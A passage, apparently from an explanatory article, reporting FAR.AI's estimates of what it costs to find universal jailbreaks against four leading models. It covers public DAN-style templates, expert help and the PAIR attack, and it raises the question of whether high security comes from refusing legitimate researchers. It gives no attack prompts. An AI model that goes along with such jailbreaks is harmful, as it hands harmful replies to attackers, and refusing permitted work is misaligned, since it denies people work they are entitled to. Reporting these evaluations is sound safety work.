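| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 200, though all four are leading models. Some of the components that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where DAN's users also found their templates. FAR.AI argues that the gap comes from differences in investment, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. An attacker who fails on one system can move to a weaker one, so good defences at two companies give limited protection overall.

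The $14,000 figure means only that the search had found nothing up to that point. The estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Its announcement gives no refusal rates for harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the two strongest systems achieved their security by refusing more legitimate chemists and security researchers.

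The test is also weak evidence about an attacker who wants one particular answer. In Franco's study, which left out the company's outer filters, PAIR succeeded on Fable 5 far too rarely to count as a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition, but it still got harmful replies to some requests.
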